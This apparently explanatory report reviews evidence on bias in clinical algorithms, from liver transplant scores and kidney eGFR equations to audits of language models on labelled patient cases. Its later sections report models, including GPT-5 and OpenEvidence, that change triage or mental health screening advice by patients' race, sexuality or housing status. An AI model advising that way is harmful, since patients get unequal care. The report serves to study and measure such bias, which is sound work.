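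The gap grew only in Plasencia's study, partly because of how the rate is calculated. The number of women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 712 to 667, although more women were on the list. But their total waiting time fell by more, 11%, because they got livers sooner, so their rate per unit of waiting time rose. Per patient, the share of women who died or became too sick fell from 8.8% to 7.7% and the share of men from 7.4% to 6.9%, which narrows the gap from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

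Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap between men and women. Their data support the conclusion that a gap remained, but not that the new score made no difference. The gap nearly halved in their figures, although only because men's survival fell more than women's, and a change that small could easily be due to chance. Their main result, a 16% higher risk of death for women, is an average over both periods, so it can't show what changed between them. They say each period lasted 443 days, but the dates they give span about 324 and 417 days. The analysis also stops following patients on the day they leave the waiting list, even if they leave because they have become too sick for surgery, so it misses some of the worst outcomes.

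The improvement may not last. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates up to September 2024. Women's odds of a transplant, relative to men's, rose by 36% when the new score took effect. Three months later the gain was 18%, and by the end of the study women's estimated relative odds were lower than before the change. Adjusting for height eliminated the difference in transplant rates between the sexes, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of fitting a liver into a small body, a problem that predicting death more accurately can't solve.

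### A checklist that clinicians must complete

Most hospital algorithms leave the decision to a clinician, but some force the clinician to consider that decision. Johns Hopkins Hospital introduced one to prevent blood clots, which often form in patients who lie still for days. Before prescribing, the clinician has to complete a checklist of the patient's risk factors and of reasons to avoid blood thinners. The tool then recommends a treatment. In *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support*, Lau, Haider and colleagues measured how many of 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 patients on medical wards were prescribed the right prevention for their risk.

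| | Black patients, before | White patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical wards | 69.5% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 88.0% |

The result shows that prescribing from memory varied between groups, and that the variation shrank when clinicians had to answer the same questions about everyone. It isn't an example of an algorithm helping a group that clinicians had neglected, because according to the abstract, Black patients had the higher rates before the tool was introduced.

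Lau and colleagues describe the disparities as eliminated. That fits the results for trauma patients, but on the medical wards a gap of 3.8 percentage points remained, and a p-value of 0.082 does not show that the gap was zero. Miss rates there fell from 38.3% to 12.0% among white patients and from 30.5% to 8.2% among Black patients. The gap between these rates halved, but their ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.46, the same pattern as in the earlier referral example. The study also compares two periods without a control group and counts prescriptions rather than blood clots. Still, prescribing improved by 14 to 29 percentage points in every group, which is hard to explain without the tool.

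Standard rules don't always narrow differences in care between groups. Tipton and colleagues describe the HEART Pathway, a set of rules for emergency patients with chest pain, at three hospitals in North Carolina. After its introduction, the share of patients sent home early without heart tests rose from 36% to 39% among white patients and from 40% to 49% among nonwhite patients. The tool more than doubled the difference between the groups, apparently without adding bias. A larger share of the nonwhite patients were at low risk, and those the tool rated low risk did not have significantly more deaths or heart attacks than white patients with the same rating.

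A score can also depend directly on a clinician's judgment. In the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse rates how urgently each patient needs care, partly from the main complaint and vital signs. At a Minnesota hospital, 59.8% of Black adults and 67.0% of white adults received a high-urgency rating after researchers matched the groups on abnormal vital signs and other factors. The Black patients may have been less ill in ways the matching missed. But if nurses underrate some patients' symptoms, the index will understate how urgently those patients need care.

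### When the algorithm only advises

A child protection trial by Grimon and Mills offers a comparison that medical studies seldom make, between people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. The trial randomized whether workers could see an algorithm's risk score when they decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. When workers could see the score, fewer children later went to the hospital with injuries, and the racial gap in investigations shrank.

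The workers achieved this even though they investigated more of the low-scoring children and fewer of the high-scoring ones than workers who couldn't see the score. One explanation is that the score summarized the family's history, so workers could concentrate on the details of the allegation. Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone, but this comparison relies on a simulation because the agency never let the score decide. The trial took place at a single agency, and serious injuries are rare, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

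Wrong advice can also do harm. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. For some cases the clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and for others from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and another rated heart failure as likely in anyone with obesity. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation.

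| | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working without AI were right 73.0% of the time. When the AI's predictions came without explanations, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as ordinary predictions raised it. The heat maps used to explain the biased models' predictions highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. This should have alerted clinicians to the problem, but seeing the heat maps did not significantly change their accuracy.

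Suppose clinicians were 73% accurate in two groups of patients and then used a model that worked well in the first group but failed in the second. If they reacted as they did in the trial, their accuracy would rise to about 76% in the first group and fall to 62% in the second, creating a gap of 14 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, since Jabbour and colleagues designed the biased models to be badly wrong. The biases also concerned age, weight and image quality rather than race, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. Even so, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a model's errors should test whether they do.

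Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested whether a model that is equally accurate for everyone avoids the problem. They showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries and asked for up to four possible diagnoses for each. Without help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

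When dermatologists and primary care physicians saw suggestions from an AI system chosen to perform about equally well across skin tones, accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by about 5 percentage points among the primary care physicians, because the advice helped them more on light skin. The gap did not clearly change among dermatologists.

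The likely reason is that physicians need some knowledge of what a disease looks like to judge a suggestion, and those who have seen few cases on dark skin may reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. The tool still improved diagnoses for patients with dark skin, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether one looks at missed diagnoses or at the gap between skin tones. Accuracy was low throughout, partly because photographs leave out what a physician would learn by touching the skin or asking questions.

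AI models have become far more accurate since these two trials, so they give wrong advice less often. But the trials were about how clinicians respond to advice, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily improve their responses.

### Counting the algorithms that helped

Tipton and colleagues conducted the broadest review of such evidence, commissioned by the US government. They found 17 studies of how 18 algorithms affected racial and ethnic differences in care or outcomes. Four algorithms were associated with smaller disparities, 13 with perpetuating or worsening them, and one with no effect.

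Most of the 17 studies did not test whether an algorithm did better or worse than people, so they don't show that algorithms reduce disparities about a fifth of the time. Eleven compared one algorithm with another, and three examined an algorithm by itself. Twelve of the 17 were modeling studies, which mostly calculated what an algorithm would have recommended for patients whose care it had not guided.

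Only three studies compared an algorithm with the situation before it existed. One was the lung study, where the gap nearly closed. Another examined new US rules for allocating kidneys, introduced in 2014. Black patients who had recently developed kidney failure joined the waiting list at a rate 19% lower than that of white patients before the rules and 12% lower afterwards. The third was the HEART Pathway, which Tipton and colleagues count as having no effect. None of the three counts as making disparities worse, which is very different from the overall count. But three studies are too few to support a general claim, and all of them compared one period with another, so other changes over time could have affected the results.

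The category of 13 also mixes different results, because an algorithm that "perpetuates" a disparity may still leave a smaller gap than clinicians would. One program in the review searched hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. It missed 32% of the Black patients who misused opioids, compared with 17% of the white patients who did. This is a serious bias, but the study did not measure how many patients in each group clinicians would have missed.

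The sample of algorithms isn't representative either. Researchers are more likely to study a tool they suspect of bias, and the care-management algorithm that predicted costs is one of the 18. The search covered studies published from January 2011 to February 2023, according to AHRQ, the federal agency that commissioned the review, so the 2008 study of MELD was too early to be included. Tipton and colleagues discuss the race-aware kidney and lung function equations separately, under ways to reduce bias.

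None of this makes the 13 findings harmless. Three studies in the review found that scores proposed for rationing intensive care in an emergency overestimated Black patients' risk of death relative to white patients'. A hospital that used these scores to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive would have wrongly moved Black patients down the list, and waiting for a before-and-after study of that harm would be reckless. One peer reviewer made a similar objection to the whole review, arguing that demanding strong evidence of harm lets harm from tools already in use continue. Another wanted more evidence from algorithms in use. Tipton and colleagues agreed that such studies would be ideal but replied that their search had found very few.

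### What the helpful cases have in common

The liver score, the lung score and the blood-clot tool all applied to every patient automatically, so no one had to remember to use them or decide who deserved them. They also replaced practices that produced unequal care. Prioritizing patients by waiting time favored those whose doctors had referred them early, and prescribing from memory left many patients without the right prevention. An algorithm can improve care less, and harm it more, when it replaces a practice that was already careful and fairly even.

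The transplant scores also predicted an outcome close to the one that mattered. MELD estimates the risk of death, and the registry records deaths on the waiting list whether or not the patient had good access to care. The care-management algorithm predicted spending, which depended on that access.

Inputs also need to be reliable for each group being compared. MELD used the same formula and target for everyone and was applied automatically to all patients, yet it helped Black patients and disadvantaged women, because creatinine understates kidney disease in women. An evaluator who checked the score only by race would have missed the harm to women.

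Automatic use is not essential, since the child protection workers were free to ignore their score. They seem to have made good use of information that the score lacked. In the skin study, the model was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but the primary care physicians were less able to judge its suggestions on dark skin. When a tool only advises, an evaluator therefore has to test how clinicians perform while using it, separately for each group of patients.

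## Language models tested against physicians

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and replies to written prompts. Doctors can ask the same model to rate a patient's pain, choose a drug or draft a letter. It has no single formula, label or threshold to inspect, so researchers look for bias in its answers. They usually run a vignette audit, giving the model the same written case several times and changing only the patient's stated demographic group.

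### How a vignette audit works

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models recommend less pain relief for some groups of patients. The main part of their audit went like this:

1. They wrote a case. In one, a 38-year-old has had sudden pain from the left flank to the groin for three hours, has vomited twice and can't sit still.
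2. They made eight copies that differed only in the patient's race and sex, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman".
3. They asked the same questions about each copy: how severe the pain was from 0 to 10, and whether to give no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.
4. They ran each copy several times, because language models choose their words partly at random.
5. They subtracted the answer for a white man from the answer for each other patient and averaged the differences.

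Small wording choices can invalidate such a test. In a trial run, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. They would have seemed fair without assessing anyone's pain, so Young and Matthews replaced the number with a description of the patient's behavior.

A difference between a model's answers to two copies of a case means little without a baseline. Researchers can compare each answer with the model's answer when no group is mentioned, which shows whether a label raised or lowered it. They can also rerun an identical prompt to see how large a difference chance can produce. To compare the model with humans, they use physicians' answers to the same labelled cases.

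### Telling bias from random variation

Suppose a model reads 100 cases, once with a white patient and once with a Black patient, and its advice on strong opioids differs in 16 of them. In nine of those cases it recommends the drug only for the white patient, and in seven only for the Black patient. When an auditor runs the white version a second time with nothing changed, the advice differs in 15 cases. Nearly all of the 16 differences could therefore be random, so the auditor can't conclude that race changed the advice in 16% of cases. The net loss of two prescriptions for Black patients isn't evidence of bias either, because if a coin toss decided the direction of each difference, the gains and losses would differ by at least two about 80% of the time.

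A low rate of change doesn't by itself show that a model is unbiased, so the auditor also has to check the direction of the changes. If all 16 changes had taken the drug away from a Black patient, the total would be just as close to the rerun figure, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, that result would occur only about once in 65,000 tries.

Young and Matthews call the variation between reruns the noise floor. They measured it in four small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The table shows how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed.

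| Model | Same prompt run again | White man replaced by another patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 2.9% | 4.5% |

If an auditor reported only the right-hand column, Gemma would look much more biased than Llama, even though most of the difference between them is due to instability.

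The noise floor also depends on the decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues, cited by Young and Matthews, found that a medical AI agent changed its action on rerun in 2.2% of decisions about intensive care but 17.9% of decisions about controlled drugs. Models still vary somewhat even when set to give fixed answers, so it seems better to measure the variation than to rely on turning down the randomness. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 audit of Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times.

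Commercial models can also change from month to month. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, asked about one case repeatedly up to August 2023, gave much the same advice whatever the patient's race or gender. By May 2024, the same prompts sometimes led ChatGPT to suggest a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

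### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an audit that UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes as the largest of its kind up to then. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that half of the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic. Thirty-one versions of each case described the patient's identity, and one left it out.

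The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income. These differences persisted after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Prompts designed to reduce bias did so in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

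As reported in Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the abstract compares the models' answers to labelled cases with their answers to the unlabelled cases and with "a physician-derived baseline". If physicians judged the cases without labels, the baseline is a clinical standard, and the audit shows how far labels move the models from it. If physicians judged the labelled cases, the audit also shows whether labels affect the models more than they affect physicians. Neither the abstract nor Mount Sinai's announcement states what the physicians saw. The phrase "clinically indicated" suggests a clinical standard, so the audit is good evidence that labels change the models' answers but poor evidence that the models are more biased than doctors. UCSF CODEX goes too far in concluding that the differences don't match what real doctors would recommend,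 because doctors might also respond to the labels.

### GPT-5 and a tool that doctors use

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels and an unlabelled control, and asked about triage, further tests, level of treatment and mental health assessment. GPT-5's answers varied with the label at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o recommended it in roughly 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. Random variation can't explain a rate of 100%. Physicians validated the cases, but the abstract compares GPT-5's answers only with GPT-4o's, not with physicians'.

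Tens of thousands of US physicians use OpenEvidence every day. It is a language model that bases its answers on medical literature. In May 2026, researchers reported in *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* that they had given it the same four types of question about 100 emergency cases with 20 labels. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but its advice on mental health screening was not:

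| Patient's label | Responses that recommended screening |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

Published guidelines cover triage and treatment in detail, so a tool that relies on the literature may have firm rules for those decisions but much less guidance on whom to screen.

A change in the answer isn't necessarily an error, though. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness than the general population, so a physician might reasonably offer them screening more often. The unlabelled rate of 9% doesn't establish the right screening rate. Too much screening can stigmatize someone who came in with a broken wrist and make them wait longer, but an illness can be missed if there is too little.

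Auditors often have to assume that the correct answer is the same for everyone. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assumed this for race and sex in emergency triage because US guidelines have no separate rules for either, though they conceded that sex might sometimes justify a different decision. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Claude 3. Some models rated men and women differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups. Patient outcomes are a firmer test. Young and Matthews cite an outcome-based triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

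### Pain and opioids

US studies covering two decades show that clinicians give Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than white patients, which makes pain treatment a natural place to look for racial bias. In 2021, researchers found that the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 also recommended different treatment for different combinations of race and gender in a set of cases called Q-Pain. The pattern seemed to have disappeared by 2024, when a team at Mass General Brigham changed the race and sex of patients in 40 real cases and found no effect on the opioids that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended.

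Young and Matthews extended this work to 17 models in November 2026. They used 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own, which they drafted with help from a language model and no clinician reviewed. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3 235B. They tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 responses.

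None of the 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. Six differences were significant under a looser correction applied within each configuration, and all six favored Black patients. In one, DeepSeek with reasoning offered Black men an opioid in 94% of its answers, compared with 84% for white men.

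The result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. The least precise comparison on the Q-Pain cases can't rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often a model offers an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for another patient to be offered one more often. The commercial models were small, cheap versions, so the audit provides less evidence about their developers' strongest models.

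Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For a white man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The same version of Gemma recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often on a commercial service than in compressed form on a local computer. The cause could be the compression, the software or the format of the prompt. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of another installation applies to its own.

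The Mount Sinai team found large differences and Young and Matthews found almost none because they tested different models and asked different questions. The largest differences in the emergency cases concerned mental health assessments and labels such as "homeless", neither of which the pain audit covered. A model could therefore pass one audit and fail the other without the results contradicting each other.

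### Labels, names and dialect

How a case conveys the patient's group can also affect the result. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so "a Black woman" may trigger caution that a name does not. Young and Matthews tested this by replacing the label with names such as Lakisha Washington and Greg Baker. They expected Black and Hispanic names to receive lower pain ratings, but found no such pattern. Ratings were higher for Black patients than for white patients in 15 of 17 configurations with explicit labels and in 12 of 17 with names. The typical difference was a few hundredths of a point with either method.

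Names also suggest a person's age, class and region, which can distort comparisons by race. In the first set of cases, Gemma seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than white men's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, so they could trace most of this difference to one name. Other patients scored on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, the other white man. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the audit might have reported a racial difference that was due to his name.

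Dialect is a subtler cue than a label or a name because it signals the patient's group only through grammar and word choice. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that language models are biased against speakers of African American English even when the models' overt statements about race are unbiased. Safety training that teaches a model to be careful with the word "Black" may not change how it responds to a sentence in that dialect. In medicine, the model might also misunderstand what the patient is describing, which would need a different remedy. An audit that varies only labels or names can't detect either problem.

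Some researchers look for associations between groups and qualities directly. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and Qwen3, to assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. Their score is

share of positive words given to group A + share of negative words given to group B − 1

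which is 0 if the groups are treated alike and 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time. The average for race was 0.61, about what a model would get by following the stereotype for 80% of the words (0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6). In a second test, the models invented a white and a Black patient and then chose which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". Stronger associations in the first test predicted stereotyped choices in the second.

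These tests show that safety training leaves stereotyped associations in place. They are weaker evidence about care, because the models had to choose between two groups without any medical facts, and the analysis dropped answers that didn't fit the format. Jia and colleagues also didn't test clinicians, who might well have scored as high.

### People and models on the same cases

Few studies compare people and models directly. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated a well-known experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each of 222 medical students and residents had rated the pain of one white and one Black patient, with either a kidney stone or a fracture, and then judged 15 statements about biological differences between races, 11 of which were false. The trainees' answers came from the original 2016 experiment, according to Beth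 Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024). Deb and Rodman gave each model every trainee's age, sex and training year, so that it answered as that trainee's "twin".

| | Trainees | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pain rating | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| False statements judged at least possibly true | 12% | 9% | 24% |

Neither the trainees nor the models rated Black and white patients' pain significantly differently. But raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give the Black patient a high rating. Deb and Rodman conclude that this held for both humans and models, though their odds ratio pools the trainees with both models and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.64, so it provides little evidence about either model separately. The clearest finding is that Gemini Pro accepted twice as many false beliefs as the trainees, while GPT-4 did not. Both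 models are more than two years old.

In another comparison, the models seem to have been less biased than physicians. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, a literature review, describes a study of depression in which ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, recommended treatment that did not differ significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. In earlier research by Dumesnil and colleagues, French physicians tended to prescribe drugs with psychotherapy for upper-class patients and drugs alone for lower-class ones. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, similarly gave chatbots published cases on gender, race and social class that researchers had already tested on large samples of clinicians.

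Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and recruited their own experts. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, they gave the same cases to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases described people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, and the experts and models judged whether they needed long-term help from another person, a decision that Polish disability boards have to make. The researchers varied the order of the information and the patient's facial expression in a photograph, but not the patient's race or class. They found no significant effect of order or expression on experts or models, though with so few participants they could have missed a modest one.

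The models agreed more with the physicians than with the psychologists. Both the models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did, and they interpreted "basic life needs" mainly as survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social contact. The same model could therefore look unbiased compared with physicians but too strict compared with psychologists. Anyone designing a human baseline has to determine who would have made the decision without the model.

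### Why written cases may predict little about care

The trainees in the pain experiment rated Black and white patients about equally on average, yet studies of real care find that Black patients get less pain relief. Some of that disparity may come from causes other than doctors' judgment, and trainees may differ from experienced doctors. But if a written test doesn't reveal a gap among people, passing it is weak evidence that a model would treat patients equally in practice.

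A written case contains only the details someone has already judged relevant. Notes from a real clinic may already reflect unequal testing and history-taking, and a model that treats every note alike will carry those inequalities forward. Notes can also disparage a patient, and Young and Matthews cite an audit in which a single disparaging sentence led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. An audit that changes only the patient's demographic details excludes these sources of bias by design.

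The test format also matters, because most audits ask for a number or a choice from a short list, while a doctor might paste in ten pages of records and discuss them with the model. Clinicians may also answer a survey more carefully than they treat patients at the end of a night shift. The trials of biased advice showed that the effect on patients also depends on what clinicians do with an answer. The OpenEvidence audit tested a tool in daily use, but it used written cases and measured the tool's answers rather than the care patients received.

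### What a proper human baseline would require

Three of the studies described here, on pain ratings, depression and published bias vignettes, compare models' answers with people's on cases that vary the patient's group. All three took the human answers from earlier research, and the people in the pain study were trainees. The large Mount Sinai audit would be a fourth if its physicians saw the labels giving each patient's group. None of these studies is known to have given practicing physicians and current models the same labelled cases at the same time.

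The single-case ChatGPT trial comes closest to the right design. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to a version of the case with either a white man or a Black woman, without telling them that the study concerned bias. Showing each physician only one version matters because someone who sees both can guess the study's purpose and make the answers match. But one case can't represent all of medicine, and because race and sex changed together, their effects can't be separated.

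A proper physician baseline would use many cases and show each physician only one version of each. Physicians and models would get the same questions in the same format, and the physicians would get no AI advice. Some physicians would answer the same case again weeks later, because physicians' answers, like models', can vary even when the case doesn't change. An independent panel that didn't know the patient's group would judge which answers were right, or the researchers would use cases with known outcomes.

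Measuring bias in physicians requires many answers. If physicians offer an opioid to 70% of white patients and 60% of Black patients, a study needs about 350 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and more if each physician answers several cases. With 35 physicians, that means at least 20 cases each. Cost probably explains why such studies are rare. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all of their responses from commercial services. Wodziński and colleagues paid each of their 35 experts about €130, roughly €4,500 in total, and still struggled to recruit them.

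## Why encoded errors last, and how the kidney and oximeter errors were tackled

A bias in an algorithm can persist long after it is found. The race coefficient entered the kidney equations in 1999 and stayed for more than 20 years. Pulse oximeters still read too high on dark skin, 36 years after Jubran and Tobin reported the problem. An error in a formula can last longer than a clinician's mistaken habit because the formula can stay in use after everyone who worked on it has retired.

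### What keeps an error in place

Doctors rarely have to ask for an eGFR, because most creatinine tests are part of a standard panel and the laboratory's software adds the estimate. Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations*, cite a 2019 survey of 6,200 laboratories, 92% of which reported eGFR. Of these, 34% used the 2009 CKD-EPI equation and 43% used a 2006 version of the older MDRD equation. The other 23% used formulas that are unsuitable for modern creatinine measurements. The use of unsuitable formulas had nothing to do with race, and it probably continued because nobody had updated the software.

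Once a number appears on every report, other rules come to depend on it. Hospitals use eGFR to decide when to refer a patient, how much of a drug to give and who may donate a kidney. A race term in the equation therefore affects patients even if their doctors have never heard of the term. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the transplant threshold, an eGFR of 20, sooner when the estimate left out the race term.

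New devices can inherit the errors of old ones. According to Sleep Review, the FDA clears an oximeter for medical use if it is similar enough to a device already on the market. If the older device reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin, a new one with the same error can still count as similar.

Errors also end up in medical records. Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 has an eGFR of 62 if he is recorded as Black and 54 if he isn't, and values below 60 count as kidney disease. Only the man not recorded as Black is likely to have a diagnosis on record. A model trained to predict recorded diagnoses would therefore rate Black men as healthier than other men with the same creatinine. This is the same kind of label bias as in the care-management algorithm.

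Correcting the laboratory's equation does not correct the old diagnoses. It can also mislead a model that uses eGFR as an input, because the Black man's eGFR drops from 62 to 56 on the day the laboratory switches equations, as if he had lost a tenth of his kidney function. People, too, can mistake this drop for a real decline, and Miller and colleagues advise laboratories not to put old and new values on the same trend line.

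No one was clearly responsible for checking for such errors. Laboratories had to measure creatinine correctly, but they took the equation from published research. The researchers who published it were not responsible for who later got a kidney. Oximeter manufacturers had to meet an overall accuracy limit, which a biased device can meet.

### What makes an error correctable

The same features that spread an error can help to correct it. People can criticize a race coefficient once it is published. For a patient tested in 2012, a hospital can use the stored creatinine result, age and sex to calculate what a different equation would have shown, but it can't rerun a doctor's decision that year not to refer someone. Replacing the formula also changes the result for every later patient, whereas doctors have to be retrained one at a time, and the effect often wears off.

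How quickly a correction spreads depends on who controls the formula. Thousands of laboratories each ran their own copy of the kidney equation. The AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that soon after the race-free equation was published in late 2021, the College of American Pathologists urged its members to adopt it. Bonislawski (2022) reports a March 2022 survey in which 76.9% of the responding laboratories knew of the new equations but only 30.3% had adopted them. More than half of those that had not adopted them were unsure when they would.

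### Removing race from kidney reports

Some hospitals stopped reporting eGFR by race before there was a new equation. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* (Boutin-Foster, Clare and colleagues, 2023) describes how students at the University of Washington got race removed from eGFR reports there in May 2020. San Francisco General Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco, made the same change under pressure from a petition with 700 signatures. According to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, reclassified one in three of its Black patients when it made the change.

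Simply deleting the coefficient made Black patients' estimates too low. Miller and colleagues warn that doctors might then give some patients too little chemotherapy or too low an antibiotic dose. A patient's eGFR could also change just because they went to a different hospital.

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to agree on one method. It worked from September 2020 to June 2021, weighed 26 approaches and heard testimony from patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023). Its final report recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 creatinine equation. Miller and colleagues list the task force's reasons: the equation didn't use race, its development data were diverse, every laboratory could start using it at once, its accuracy was acceptable, and its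 consequences would not fall disproportionately on one group.

Accuracy was only one of several goals behind this choice. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, but in 2019 only 2% of about 3,900 US laboratories ran that test themselves, and most of the rest sent samples elsewhere. The change that needed only new software came before the more accurate remedy, which required equipment, money and training.

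Even the software change took some work. The university hospital of SUNY Downstate in Brooklyn first met with the city health department's team in November 2021 and began reporting the new eGFR on February 28, 2022. In between, doctors, laboratory staff, programmers and lawyers discussed whether the change might harm patients, expose the hospital to lawsuits or overload the laboratory. They had reason to be careful, because in a study of 327 of the hospital's Black outpatients, deleting race from the MDRD equation would have moved 73% of those in stage 3a kidney disease to the more severe stage 3b.

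The national transplant network, OPTN, could act much faster. Its board voted in June 2022 to ban race-based eGFR calculations, and the ban took effect at every transplant program in the country on July 27. But it didn't help people already on the list who could have joined earlier.

### Giving back waiting time

Waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, so a late start can delay a patient's transplant by years. The network first proposed a voluntary process for transplant programs to apply for extra waiting time on behalf of affected Black candidates, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The final policy, which the board approved in December 2022, made participation mandatory. It took effect on January 5, 2023, and programs had until January 3, 2024, to comply, according to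 UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

Each program had to tell all its candidates about the policy, work out which Black candidates qualified, apply for their credits and confirm to the network that it had finished. A candidate qualified if an old test result gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.

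Suppose a laboratory recorded the 50-year-old man's creatinine of 3.6 in March 2018. The report would have shown an eGFR of 21.5 for a Black patient and 18.6 for anyone else. His waiting time began when he started dialysis in December 2020. If his transplant program finds the 2018 report, his waiting time will start in March 2018 instead, and he will gain two years and nine months.

Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that, under the policy, a program could submit either a new calculation with a race-free equation or an old report in which the figure for non-Black patients was low enough. That old figure falls to 20 at a slightly lower creatinine than the 2021 equation's does, so an old report can qualify this man earlier than a new calculation would.

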